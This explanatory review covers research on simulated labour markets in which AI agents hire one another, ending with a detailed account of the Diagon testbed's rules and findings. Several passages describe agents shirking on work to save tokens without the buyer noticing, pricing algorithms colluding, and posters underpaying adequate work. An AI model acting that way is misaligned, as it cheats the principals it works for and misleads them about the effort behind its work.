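# Testbeds for AI-agent cognitive labour markets: what simulated markets show about pricing, specialisation and failure

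## What an AI-agent labour market is and what a testbed for one contains

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan a task, operate tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and act for someone without step-by-step instructions. When agents buy and sell mental work such as code, data analysis and documents among themselves, they form a cognitive labour market. Such markets are very new. Several job boards for agents appeared in early 2026, and in June the cryptocurrency exchange OKX announced a marketplace where agents hire each other and settle payments (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). Researchers study how these markets behave by building testbeds, which are programmable markets where they set the rules, choose the agents and record what happens. The two central testbeds are Diagon, described in *When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu,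 Shang and Jin, 2026), and AI-Work, a simulated gig platform described in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026).

A single transaction shows most of the parts of such a market. Suppose a small retailer wants last year's sales records cleaned up and summarised in a report. The retailer is the principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for. Its agent, the poster, is weak at data analysis, so it posts the task on the market with a description and a budget of $5. Three other agents, each with its own principal, reply with a price and a short plan for the work. The poster compares the bidders' prices, plans and records of past jobs, then hires one for $3. That agent, the contractor, decides which language model to run and how much computing to use, then writes and delivers the report. The poster checks the report and pays. Both agents' records now include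 the outcome, which future trading partners can look up.

Diagon follows nearly this sequence. The process can go wrong if the poster hires a contractor that cannot do the job, the contractor skimps on the work, or the poster misjudges a good report and pays too little for it.

### How AI labour differs from human labour

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or less, and model developers usually charge by the token. A contractor's labour cost is therefore its token bill, which it learns only when the job is over. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 programming problems. When the same model repeated a problem, its most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases the token counts differed 30-fold. Most of the cost came from input, because an agent re-reads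 its growing history at every step. The user also pays for failed attempts. A contractor that bids $3 for a job it expects to cost $1.50 makes no profit if the run costs twice that.

Counting tokens is not enough to determine the cost either. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the text that tools returned to an agent raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover what was missing.

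Copying has a greater effect on the structure of the market. A sought-after human freelancer has to turn work away, whereas the owner of a sought-after agent can run more copies of it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, therefore expect an almost unlimited supply of agents, with computing power rather than time limiting how many negotiations an agent can hold at once. The number of jobs one agent can do at the same time is its concurrency. Chiu and colleagues compare the result to the software industry, where cheap copying lets a few firms dominate, and contrast it with cars and furniture, where each extra unit is costly to make. Copies of one agent may also all make the same mistake, so their errors do not average out as those of different human analysts tend to. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, raise this risk for the economy as a whole.

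Agents also have no wage floor, since the minimum-wage laws and living costs that set one for people do not apply to software. Prices need not fall to zero, though, because a contractor that bids below its token bill loses money for its principal. Shahidi and colleagues also note that prices could rise with the stakes of a job if more computing produces better work. Of the two main testbeds, Diagon charges agents for the computing they use and AI-Work does not, so there is less to stop a price war in AI-Work.

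Chiu and colleagues expect low hiring costs to open a market for very small jobs, such as writing a single program, where briefing a human would take longer than doing the work. Diagon suggests some caution, since its designers found that a contract for one task could not cover the cost of the tokens agents spent deciding whether and how to trade it.

### Terms from economics

Adverse selection arises when the buyer cannot see the seller's ability. Suppose half the contractors write reports that are worth $5 to the retailer and cost $4 to produce, while the other half write reports that are worth $2 and cost $1. The retailer cannot tell them apart, so it will pay at most the average value of $3.50. At that price the good contractors lose money and leave, and only the poor ones remain. The economist George Akerlof showed that a whole market can shrink in this way. Among AI agents, the problem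 should be worst for newcomers because they have no work history. Test scores help somewhat, but they are an uncertain guide to performance on real jobs.

Moral hazard arises when the buyer cannot see the seller's effort. The contractor in the example could run a cheap model, skip the checking and keep the savings, and the poster would see only the finished report. Whether AI agents will shirk is disputed. Hadfield and Koh observe that most people dislike work and that designers could in principle build agents without that dislike. They also warn that designers cannot fully specify what they want from an agent, so nobody can be sure what it is optimising. Chiu and colleagues suggest that an agent might also shirk to cut its computing costs. The contractor would have this incentive even without a dislike of work, because its principal gains from every token saved as long as the poster does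 not notice.

Reputation, the record of past work or payments that others can look up, partly solves both problems. It gives the buyer some evidence of the seller's ability and the seller a reason to protect future income.

An incomplete contract leaves some outcomes unspecified. The retailer's agent can ask for "a clear summary of sales", but it cannot list in advance every way a summary might be unclear. Almost all contracts are incomplete, and Business Insider's *Bonuses, risk and moral hazard* gives the usual reason, which is that performance is too hard to measure accurately. Someone therefore has to judge the work after it is done. In Diagon the poster does this and can pay anywhere from half to all of the agreed price. This protects the poster against bad work, but it also lets a careless or mean poster underpay the contractor for good work.

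In a first-price sealed-bid auction for a job, contractors cannot see each other's bids, and the winner is paid what it bid. The lowest bid wins in the textbook version, but in a testbed the job's poster may also weigh reputation and the proposed method. A contractor with cost c that bids b has an expected profit of (b − c) × P(b), where P(b) is its chance of winning. If its cost is $2, a bid of $3 that wins 60% of the time earns 60 cents on average, and a bid of $4 that wins 25% of the time earns 50 cents. The contractor has to guess P(b), and it guesses better if it has seen what earlier winners charged, so whether to reveal past prices is one of the rules researchers vary.

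Comparative advantage explains why even an agent that is better at everything can gain from trade. Suppose agent A can produce a piece of code for $1 and a report for $2, while agent B needs $4 and $3. Each must deliver one piece of code and one report. Working alone, they spend $10 in total. If A writes both pieces of code and B writes both reports, they spend $8. But this assumes that A has room for only two jobs. If A can run copies of itself, the cheapest arrangement is for A to do all four jobs for $6, which leaves B with nothing to sell. Concurrency therefore affects whether a market of agents leads to a division of labour or to one dominant seller.

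### The four parts of a testbed

Every testbed contains agents, tasks, market rules and measurements.

The agents may be language models with a prompt, a memory and a set of tools, or simple programs that bid at random or by a fixed formula. Researchers use the simple programs to check that the market works at all and as a baseline for comparison with the language models.

Tasks are either real or simulated. In a real task, an agent does work such as querying a database, and a program scores the result. In a simulated task, researchers give each agent a hidden skill number, and the simulation draws a quality score from it. Real tasks are slow and expensive; one in Diagon can take up to 15 minutes. Simulated tasks make it affordable to run hundreds of rounds, but they show only how agents price and compete, because the agents do no actual work.

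Market rules determine who gets work, how it is paid for, and what records and penalties exist. Liu and colleagues call these allocation, contracts and enforcement, and argue that any workable market must address all three. The researcher changes one rule, such as whether bidders see past prices, and reruns the market with the same agents and tasks. Platform owners can rarely make such a clean comparison, because their users, tasks and competitors change in the meantime.

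Researchers measure prices, earnings, work quality and the number of agents that win jobs. Many studies also report some form of surplus, the value of the delivered work minus the cost of producing it. In a testbed with scored tasks, the researcher knows the correct answers, which is a large advantage over a real market. If a poster pays half price for a correct report, the researcher can see that the poster was wrong, whereas on a live platform the same payment would look like a complaint about bad work.

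### How a testbed differs from a benchmark or a simulated human

A benchmark scores one agent at a time on a fixed set of problems. SWE-bench Verified, the source of the 500 programming problems above, gives an agent a fault in a real software project and runs tests on its repair. The score does not depend on which other agents take the test, whereas an agent's income in a market depends on its competitors. The same agent may win most jobs against expensive rivals and almost none against cheap ones. Hadfield and Koh argue that small differences in behaviour can grow large once many agents respond to one another, and in 2025 they found few evaluations that measured agents in groups. A testbed can still take its tasks from benchmarks, as Diagon does from three of them.

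Another line of research uses language models as stand-ins for people. The economist John Horton gave models classic experiments on fairness and sharing, and asked whether their choices resembled those of human subjects. A model that behaves unlike a person fails as a stand-in, but such behaviour is a finding in an agent market, where researchers are studying the model itself. Chiu and colleagues make this distinction explicitly. Testbeds have the advantage that the software in the experiment can be the same software that people later deploy. However, their results become less applicable over time, because developers replace their models every few months and the next generation may trade differently.

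### Three statistics

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when all agents hold the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent in a very large group holds everything. To compute it, researchers add up the absolute differences between all ordered pairs of agents and divide by 2n² times the mean, where n is the number of agents. Four agents with $1, $1, $1 and $5 have a Gini coefficient of 0.375, and the maximum for four agents is 0.75. The coefficient does not measure how rich the agents are, so a market in which everyone earns the same tiny amount scores 0.

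Cohen's d, a standardised effect size, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of the data's spread. If agents average $12 under one rule and $10 under another, with a standard deviation of $4, then d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In simulations, the size of d can depend on whether researchers compare run averages or individual agents. Average wealth in Diagon varies by about 6% from one run to the next, so a rule that shifted it by 6% would have a "large" d of about 1 across run averages, but a much smaller d across individual agents, whose wealth differs widely.

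A seed is one independent run of the same simulated market with fresh randomness. Twenty-five agents in one market don't count as 25 independent observations, because one agent's early lucky win changes what the others can earn. Running several seeds shows whether a result holds despite such luck. Liu and colleagues tested each rule change with one seed in their first version and ten in the July 2026 version, so the later figures are more reliable. Running more seeds doesn't test whether the result would hold with other tasks, models or rules.

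### Why researchers want to test the rules early

Market rules become harder to change as people come to depend on them. An agent's owner tunes it to the existing way of ranking bids. Contractors spend months building a record under one rating system, and a new system could make that record worthless. Liu and colleagues take this argument from the economic history of institutions and from human platforms, and add experiments in which pricing algorithms quickly settled into fixed patterns. The evidence is indirect, because agent markets are too young to have shown lock-in. Shahidi and colleagues, however, expect that users' own agents, working across many sites, will weaken any one platform's hold. Although software can move to a new market in seconds, its work history may not move with it, so the case for early testing looks strongest for rules about reputation.

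Speed is another reason to use a testbed. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that agents will make decisions too fast for people to supervise, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that erased about $1 trillion of share value in 15 minutes. They expect agent markets to emerge by accident and to be openly connected to the human economy, unless someone deliberately builds them otherwise, and a crisis could spread through those connections. A testbed has no such connections, so if its prices collapse, the researchers lose only the tokens they spent on the run, and they can change the rule and start again.

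## What economic theory and earlier simulated markets lead us to expect

Economic theory makes fairly definite predictions about prices, quality and specialisation in a market for AI labour. Each prediction depends on conditions that researchers can vary in a testbed, such as what buyers can see and how much sellers differ. Economists also ran artificial markets long before language models existed, first with people and then with very simple programs, and some of their findings are surprising enough to change how we should interpret results from a testbed.

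### Why prices should fall towards token cost

Suppose three contractors can each write the retailer's report for $1 in tokens, and the retailer knows that their work is equally good. If the lowest bid is $3, a rival gains by bidding $2.90, and bids keep falling until they are near $1. Human professionals partly avoid this price competition. Shahidi and colleagues attribute the high fees of human agents, such as negotiators, to the scarcity of the best ones and the extraordinary effort that large rewards motivate. Neither reason applies to AI agents, because software owners can copy a good agent and the agent gets no satisfaction from money.

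In *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind working paper, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model the effect of copying mathematically. Human specialists are in fixed supply and earn more than they could elsewhere, but anyone can add another copy of the AI for one unit of computing cost. In a large market, copies enter until the price just covers the cost of producing with them. In their worked example, an AI of roughly average human ability cuts specialists' pay from 4.15 units to 2.90, but they all keep their jobs.

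Contractors undercut each other less when their costs differ and are private. In the standard model of a first-price sealed-bid auction, n contractors have costs spread evenly up to a maximum H, and each knows only its own cost c. A contractor's best bid is c + (H − c)/n. If the maximum is $2, a contractor with a cost of $1.20 should bid $1.60 against one rival, $1.36 against four and $1.24 against nineteen. Researchers can check whether margins shrink in this way as bidders join if their testbed records both bids and token bills.

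The formula assumes that contractors know their costs, but an agent learns its token bill only after the job. Suppose the true cost is $1.50 for everyone, three contractors guess $1.00, $1.50 and $2.00, and each adds a 20-cent margin. The one that guessed $1.00 wins at $1.20 and loses 30 cents. Economists call this the winner's curse. Prices below cost may therefore come from poor estimates rather than a deliberate price war.

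Other forces hold prices up. Shahidi and colleagues recall that sellers of the same product largely continued to charge different prices online, although many economists had expected the internet to equalise prices by making offers so easy to compare. Where products differed, easier search helped buyers find the one that suited them, which could raise prices. Some sellers also made their offers deliberately hard to compare. Contractors with distinct skills could keep a margin for similar reasons.

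Sellers can also collude. If n identical contractors keep the price at $3 and share the jobs equally, one that undercuts the others gets the whole profit in that round but loses its share of later profits when the price collapses. If contractors value a dollar in the next round at δ dollars now, collusion can last only when δ is at least 1 − 1/n. That is 0.5 for two contractors and 0.95 for twenty, so having many bidders should protect the poster from collusion. Hadfield and Koh give a reason to doubt this, besides experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to collude. Agents may be able to read each other's source code, and in theory programs that can do this can cooperate even if they meet only once.

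### The lemons argument for code

The first section illustrated Akerlof's argument with good and bad reports. The argument is more striking when there are several grades of quality. Suppose a poster wants a program and five contractors offer to write it. The poster cannot judge the code but knows the range of quality on the market.

| Contractor | Value of its code to the poster | Cost of writing it |
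|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $8.00 |
| B | $8 | $6.40 |
| C | $6 | $4.80 |
| D | $4 | $3.20 |
| E | $2 | $1.60 |

The average program is worth $6, so the poster will pay no more than that. A and B would lose money at $6, so they leave. The remaining programs are worth $4 on average, which is too little for C. After C leaves, the average falls to $3, and D leaves too. Only E remains, at a price of at most $2. If each contractor had made one sale to a buyer who could see the quality, the five sales would have created $6 of value above cost, compared with the 40 cents the market now creates.

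The collapse depends on the narrow gap between cost and value. If writing each program cost only half its value, A's cost would be $5 and everyone would stay at a price of $6. Tokens are cheap compared with the value of many jobs, so adverse selection may do the most harm on difficult work that needs long, expensive runs. But an auction brings back part of the problem, because a poster that takes the lowest bid will hire E, which can always afford to bid least. If posters learn to distrust very low bids, E can raise its bid to look like the others.

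Even crude testing helps a great deal. Suppose the poster runs a few automatic checks that D and E always fail. The remaining programs are worth $8 on average, A just breaks even, and the market recovers $4.80 of the possible $6. Code is easier to check this way than a strategy memo, though a program can pass every test and still contain a security flaw that nobody tested for. A public record of past jobs can help in the same way if it reliably identifies the worst contractors.

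In a testbed with hidden quality and no records, the share of good contractors should shrink each round, and prices should fall. Adding tests or public records should stop the decline. The predicted decline depends on buyers who, like Akerlof's, know the average quality and refuse to overpay. A language model that treats every confident proposal as true would keep paying $6 for E's code. Trade would continue at a healthy-looking price while the posters lost money, so the number of completed jobs is a poor measure of whether the market works.

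### What copies of one model could gain from trade

If two agents have the same skills and costs, neither can do the other's job more cheaply, so the tokens they spend on bidding and checking are wasted. This case matters because many agents run on the same few models. A market of exact copies with no memory and unlimited concurrency is also a good test of agents' judgement, because sensible agents should stop trading in it.

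Copies of one model share the same strengths and gaps, so a team made up only of copies cannot produce what Imas and colleagues call "mosaic intelligence", the gain from combining people with different strengths. In their example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse scores. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills, which stays low if either skill is low. A coder alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and adding a second identical coder leaves it at 1.8. A coder and a writer together average 5 in both skills, so their competence is 5.

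Copies can still become different after their owners deploy them. One may have access to a private database, or have spare capacity when another is busy. Copies can also differ in experience. Suppose an agent must spend $2 reading a software project before it can work on it, and each job then costs $1. Two identical agents each have one job on project X and one on project Y. If each does its own jobs, both must read both projects, and the total cost is $12. If one takes both X jobs and the other takes both Y jobs, the total is $8. The agents began with the same skills, so the $4 saving comes entirely from reading each project once instead of twice.

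But this gain might not lead to a labour market, because the agents could share notes instead. The first agent could read project X and send its notes to the second, which could send back notes on Y. Each would then do its own jobs, and together they would again spend $8, plus the small cost of sending the notes. Agents with the same owner would probably do this, but agents working for rival companies might have to keep their notes confidential. In that case, it is better to hire the agent that already knows the project.

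Tomašev and colleagues are more optimistic about specialisation, which they expect to follow if payment reaches every agent that contributed to a result. When a user's agent calls on a second agent, which calls on a third, each would receive credit for what it added and so have a reason to concentrate on what it does best. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* offers some experimental support. It describes a system in which groups of agents gradually developed specialised roles under market-like rules, on tasks ranging from mathematics to hardware design. But those agents worked as a team, and specialisation in a market of separate principals would also have to overcome hidden quality and conflicting interests.

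### Whether AI work will happen in markets or inside firms

An owner with many agents can also assign work to them directly instead of using a market. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market is costly. Buyers must find sellers, agree terms and check the result. If a job costs c to do in-house plus g to coordinate, and p to buy plus t to arrange the purchase, a firm should buy only when p + t is less than c + g.

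Shahidi and colleagues concentrate on t, the cost of using the market. Agents may soon find prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor very cheaply, and the "Coasean singularity" in the paper's title refers to the upheaval that could follow. Hadfield and Koh pay more attention to g, the cost of organising work inside a firm. Large firms are hard to run because people communicate slowly and have private interests. Agents might have neither limitation, so firms could grow. A firm could also use the data its agents generate as they work to improve every copy of them at once. Both costs may fall together, and we can't tell from theory alone which will fall faster.

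Imas and colleagues link firm size to a coordination score y, which measures how well each worker works with others. In their worked example, output per worker is highest in a firm of size 1.75/(1 − y) − 1, so the best size is 6 at a score of 0.75 and 34 at 0.95. Above a score of 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so there is no best size. In a large enough market, one giant AI firm then takes over nearly all production. Greater skill at the tasks themselves raises output without changing the best size. The model does not cover the choice between hiring an agent and buying the same job from outside, since its firms interact only when they sell their products. Still, it suggests that if copies of an AI agent learn to coordinate very well under one owner, much of the work may never reach an open market.

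Today's agents seem far from that threshold. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate that output grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling a team multiplies its output by only about 1.4 to 1.6. They note that this understates the value of teams, because teams also finish sooner. The estimate is consistent with a market of fairly small sellers, at least for now.

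The theory papers also disagree about how well such a market would work. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to direct spending towards better products, which would show producers what people want. They worry most about congestion. Job applications have become so easy to write that many employers report receiving several times more than in earlier years, and posters could see a similar increase in bids. One possible remedy is to charge a small fee per bid. Hadfield and Koh are less confident that prices will reflect what people want, because an agent always has incomplete information about its principal's wishes. Copies of one model may make the same mistakes as a result, and these could distort prices instead of cancelling out.

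Tomašev and colleagues worry most about inequality, since stronger agents tend to negotiate better deals for their users. They suggest auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of a special currency, but concede that more capable agents may still bid more cleverly. They also want marketplaces to issue tamper-evident certificates of completed work that an agent can show to new customers. Hadfield and Koh are more cautious about permanent records, because buyers may choose mainly the few agents with long, favourable histories, and erasing some records can sometimes help. Researchers can test this disagreement by running the same simulated market with full, partial and no records and comparing quality and market concentration.

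### Vernon Smith's auctions and the random traders

The economist Vernon Smith began testing market theory in the laboratory in the 1950s. His *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962) reports six years of experiments modelled on organised stock and commodity exchanges. He used a double auction, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices until someone accepts. Each buyer knew only what the good was worth to them, and each seller knew only their own cost. *Vernon Smith's Experimental Results Supporting Competitive Equilibrium*, a set of study notes from 1Cademy, describes one session with 11 buyers and 11 sellers in which theory predicted six trades at $2. The result was close to the prediction in the first trading period, and by the fifth, prices clustered near $2.

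Smith's traders were people trying to make money, so their intelligence might explain the success. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) tested this by replacing them with programs that made random offers and had no memory or strategy. The only restriction was a budget constraint, which stopped buyers from paying more than the good was worth to them and sellers from accepting less than their cost. With this constraint, the market's efficiency came close to 100%.

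Efficiency here means traders' total gains as a share of the largest total possible. Suppose three buyers value a good at $10, $8 and $5, and three sellers have costs of $4, $6 and $9. Gains are largest when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers, in either pairing, which creates (10 + 8) − (4 + 6) = $8. If the $10 buyer instead trades with the $9 seller, the $8 buyer with the $6 seller and the $5 buyer with the $4 seller, the gains total only $4, an efficiency of 50%.

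Random traders tend to avoid the bad matches because the auction favours the buyers who value the good most and the sellers with the lowest costs. The $10 buyer bids at random between zero and $10, so half of its bids are above $5, the most the $5 buyer can bid. The $9 seller never asks for less than $9, and the other two sellers often undercut it. The highest bid and the lowest asking price trade first, so much of the sorting comes from the auction rules rather than the traders' skill. Econlib's *Experimental Economics* similarly describes Smith's first insight as the discovery that a defined set of trading rules produces an efficient price.

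Later work has narrowed this conclusion. Critics objected that prices in the random-trader simulations do not really converge, and that the budget constraint restricts the traders and so should not count as part of the market. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduced the original result and found that it depended on an overlooked trading rule, under which the market cancelled all other open offers after each trade and the traders made new ones. This supports the broader point that rules matter, but also shows that researchers can easily credit the wrong rule.

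Smarter traders can make a market less efficient. In *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency*, efficiency rose only after the researchers restricted the smart programs' freedom to trade. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports that prices still reached the competitive level when people knew everyone's values and costs, but consistently moved away from it when some traders had market power. Sunder (2022) concludes in *Importance of Being Intelligent* that some market outcomes are robust to traders' intelligence while others are sensitive to it.

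A baseline of random agents, such as the one in AI-Work, therefore helps researchers avoid attributing to language models the efficiency that the market's rules produce. If random bidders achieve 90% efficiency and language models achieve 92%, the models account for at most two percentage points.

A labour market is also a harder case than Smith's auctions. His traders exchanged identical goods, whereas one program or report may be much better than another, and an efficient double auction does not reveal which is better. The budget constraint is harder to satisfy too, because a contractor must predict its token bill to avoid a loss, while random traders in Gode and Sunder's market were given their exact costs. Random agents in a labour testbed would therefore need either a known cost, which would make their task unrealistically easy, or a rule for guessing it.

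### Agent-based computational economics

Gode and Sunder's method belongs to agent-based computational economics, a field that the economist Leigh Tesfatsion did much to establish. Traditional models usually assume that a market has reached equilibrium, a state in which nobody wants to change what they are doing, and calculate what that state looks like. An agent-based researcher instead writes rules for individual buyers and sellers, sets the starting conditions and runs the program. Prices, shortages and dominant firms may emerge from the agents' interactions, and the researcher can see how they developed. This approach is useful when a market may never settle down, or when the path it takes affects where it ends up.

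The approach also suits the design of new markets. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* recommends keeping traders' behaviour simple and constant while changing small details of the rules, so that any difference in results must come from the rules.

The traditional weakness of agent-based models is that researchers invent the agents' behaviour. If a model's traders copy their neighbours and the market crashes, the crash may only reflect the decision to make them copy. Using language models as the agents removes much of the freedom to invent behaviour, because their behaviour comes mostly from training that the market's designer did not control. But it also makes the results harder to explain. When a market of simple programs crashes, a researcher can find and delete the line of code that caused it. A language model's behaviour can't be traced to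 a line of code, and its own explanation of a bid may be wrong, so researchers have to infer the cause by changing the prompt, the model or the rules and running the market again.

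## Diagon: a test market in which agents carry out the work they trade

Liu and colleagues built Diagon, a test market in which 25 language-model agents hire one another for tasks with known answers. They described it in April 2026 in *When Agent Markets Arrive*. By July they had retitled the paper *Diagon* and withdrawn or softened several of its conclusions.

### The agents and their tasks

The 25 agents use five models, each from a different family: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GLM 4.7 Flash and DeepSeek v3.2. Each family has one agent for each of five skills: coding and engineering, data science, documents and finance, data querying, and web and media. A skill is a private package of instructions, documentation and helper scripts. Having only one agent for each combination of family and skill affects several of the results.

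Each agent has two layers. A long-lived "trader" decides what to bid, whom to hire and how much to pay, and keeps notes from one round to the next. When it wins a contract, it starts a temporary "worker" to do the job, choosing the worker's model and how much reasoning it should do. All workers run on one of three Claude models, whatever the trader's model family, so the families differ in how they trade but not in which models do the work. The families also differ in token price, at $5 per million output tokens for Claude Haiku and 38 cents for DeepSeek, so a Claude agent could end up poorer than a DeepSeek agent with the same judgement.

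The 234 tasks come from three benchmarks. SkillsBench supplies 47 professional jobs, such as processing data or producing a document. ToolQA supplies 112 questions that an agent answers by searching data on subjects such as flights, restaurants and academic papers. The other 75, from BFCL v4, require correctly written calls to software functions. Programs score each result from 0 to 1, but the poster must judge it without seeing the score. Nearly half the tasks are look-up questions with one right answer, which makes them narrower than much of the work people would want to outsource.

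### One round of trading

Every agent starts with $1 and no trading record. In each of the 24 rounds, it goes through eight steps:

1. Its principal gives it two new tasks.
2. It posts both on the market, because the rules forbid agents to do their own tasks.
3. Other agents read the task description, the reward and the poster's payment record, and submit sealed bids with a price and a short proposal.
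4. The poster hires one bidder or rejects them all. The reward for an unsold task rises by 15% after each failure, so a $10 reward becomes $11.50 and then $13.23.
5. The contractor chooses a worker and gives it a plan and any relevant skill package. The worker does the job in an isolated workspace.
6. The poster inspects the result and the contractor's record, then pays between 50% and 100% of the winning bid.
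7. The principal receives the result and pays the poster the task's reward.
8. The market adds the payment to both agents' records, and the agents revise their notes on strategy.

The guaranteed half payment stops posters from taking work for nothing, a practice that the designers expected would drive contractors out of the market. It also pays a contractor half its price even when the work fails completely.

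An agent's reputation record shows the average share of the agreed price that it has paid as a poster and the average share it has received as a contractor. The contractor score depends entirely on what other agents decide to pay, so an unfair underpayment damages it as much as a deserved one. The formulas in the April version put both kinds of payment in a single list, which would make a poster that underpays look like a poor contractor, but the July version describes separate records. Newcomers start with an average of zero, the lowest possible score.

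Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest. The copy has the same model and skill as the richest agent and takes over the removed agent's remaining money, but it starts without a record. A standard run lasts 24 rounds, so it replaces at most four agents. Liu and colleagues chose this length because wealth rankings and trading patterns had settled by then. In a 48-round extension, the five richest agents at round 24 were still the five richest at the end, but underpayment was still rising.

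### What a contract is worth

Two formulas set the money at stake:

Reward = B · m · c_ref / s

Cost = B · c_ex + c_bb

Here c_ref is the reference cost, the price of the tokens that a standard model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, uses on the task. Harder tasks have a lower success rate s, so dividing by s raises their reward. The markup m is 5, and B is the number of similar units of work in one contract, normally 10. The contractor's worker spends c_ex on each unit, and c_bb is the cost of the trader's thinking, which does not depend on the size of the contract.

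Suppose a task has a reference cost of $0.10 and a success rate of 0.5. The reward is 10 × 5 × $0.10 / 0.5 = $10. A contractor wins with a bid of $6, and its worker spends exactly the reference cost, or $1 for the batch. Each side also spends $0.50 on thinking.

| | Poster pays in full ($6) | Poster pays half ($3) |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's profit | $4.50 | $1.50 |
| Poster's profit | $3.50 | $6.50 |
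| Combined profit | $8.00 | $8.00 |

Underpayment moves $3 from one agent to the other and leaves the total unchanged. The poster gains immediately, so only its reputation and any tendency toward fairness its model learned in training discourage it from underpaying.

With a single unit of work, the reward falls to $1 and an equivalent bid is 60 cents. The contractor spends 10 cents on the work and 50 cents on thinking, so it breaks even. The poster pays 60 cents and spends another 50 cents on thinking to earn $1, so it loses 10 cents. In the experiments, after 12 rounds with one unit per contract, the average balance was −$5.48 and 16 of the 27 agents that had taken part were bankrupt. With five units the average was $33.17, and with ten it was about $85. These three averages lie close to a straight line, which implies that each agent spent roughly $1.35 a round on thinking and would have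 broken even with about two units per contract.

### Whether trade beats self-execution

In the self-execution condition, each agent decides whether to accept its own tasks and then runs the worker itself. Liu and colleagues compare the two systems by surplus, which is the reward multiplied by the quality score, minus the cost of computing. Surplus per completed task was 1.58 times as high in the market as under self-execution. Each dollar of computing produced $2.20 of surplus in the market and $1.42 under self-execution. The market also had a higher average quality score (0.545 compared with 0.459) and a higher pass rate (59.3% compared with 49.7%).

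Part of this advantage comes from sending tasks to agents with the right skill. To estimate how much, the researchers raised the quality of the self-executing agents' work to approximate what matching skills would have produced. This lowered the ratio from 1.58 to 1.38, so matching accounts for about a third of the gain. They attribute the other two-thirds to competitive bidding, reputation and repeated dealings. But that share is what remained after the adjustment, so it would also include any difference in the choice of workers or in which tasks agents completed. Surplus per completed task also leaves out the tasks that nobody completed. These were nearly half of the tasks in the market, where three standard runs issued 3,600 new tasks and recorded 1,957 sales.

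The ratio also depends on the markup, which the researchers chose. If agents behaved the same way at a markup of 2.5, surplus per dollar of computing would be about 2.9 times as high in the market as under self-execution. At a markup of 10, it would be 1.4 times as high. The market does better in both cases, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

The April version led with a more striking result, that agents in the market ended with 3.2 times the wealth of self-executing agents, but the payoff equations make this comparison unfair. A self-executing agent receives the reward multiplied by its quality score, so work that scores 0.46 on a $10 task earns $4.60. A poster in the market appears to receive the full $10 however bad the work is, because the equation for its profit omits quality. At the average quality of self-executed work, this difference alone would more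 than double the money entering the market. The July surplus measure removes the problem from the main comparison by multiplying the reward by quality in both conditions.

It does not remove the effect on behaviour. If posters really keep the full reward, they always profit most by hiring the cheapest bidder, however good or bad its work is. Hard tasks become especially attractive, since a success rate of 0.1 raises the reward in the example to $50 whether or not the work succeeds. If posters still care about quality, it must be because of their instructions or training. A fairer test would pay the poster according to the score of the work it buys.

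Wealth was more equal in the market only in relative terms. The Gini coefficient was 0.33 in the market and 0.42 under self-execution, but average wealth was $166.00 against $50.50, so the average gap between two agents was about $110 in the market and $43 outside it. Full rewards probably also lowered the market's Gini coefficient, because every agent receives two new tasks a round and earns the whole reward on any it sells. Contracts were less equally distributed in the market, with a Gini coefficient of 0.39 against 0.28.

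### How well posters judge finished work

The April version includes a breakdown of payments by quality from three standard runs:

| Quality score | Trades | Average share of the bid paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete failure) | 718 | 59% |
| 0.01 to 0.49 | 78 | 67% |
| 0.50 to 0.99 | 358 | 87% |
| 1 (fully correct) | 803 | 98% |

Posters recognised fully correct work very reliably and paid for it, even though paying half would have earned them more. They largely treated quality as pass or fail, and payment rose sharply at a score of 0.5. Liu and colleagues found that posters could barely distinguish degrees of poor work. The correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16 among tasks scoring between 0 and 0.5, and that range contains so few trades that even this weak relationship could be chance.

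The most widely applicable finding is that 14% of adequate work (work scoring at least 0.5) received less than 95% of the agreed price. Only 5% of work scoring 0.9 or more was underpaid, so most of the underpaid work was only partly correct. A poster that pays 80% of the price for a report scoring 0.7 may be justified.

Posters also made mistakes in the contractor's favour, paying at least 95% of the price for about a quarter of the inadequate work. Posters underpaid in 39.1% of all trades, or about 765 of 1,957. Only about 163 of these involved adequate work, which leaves roughly 600 underpayments among the 796 trades with inadequate work. In a real market, the principal would bear the cost of paying for inadequate work.

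Reputation affected payment even for work of the same quality. Quality was the strongest predictor of underpayment among seven facts known before payment, but contractors with poorer records were also more likely to be underpaid. Posters see the record when they decide what to pay, so one unfair decision could make the next more likely. The effect was fairly small. Among contractors that delivered adequate work, the underpaid ones had records 0.23 standard deviations worse than the others. A platform could prevent this feedback by showing the record when agents choose a contractor and hiding it when they evaluate the work.

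### Roles and repeated trade

Although every agent can both buy and sell, some model families gradually became net contractors and others net posters. Liu and colleagues interpret this as spontaneous specialisation, but every agent has to post two new tasks a round, so none can choose to specialise in posting. This suggests that a net poster is mainly an agent that wins few contracts, perhaps because it bids too high. The result is still a division of labour, but it looks more like some agents outcompeting others than like agents discovering different talents.

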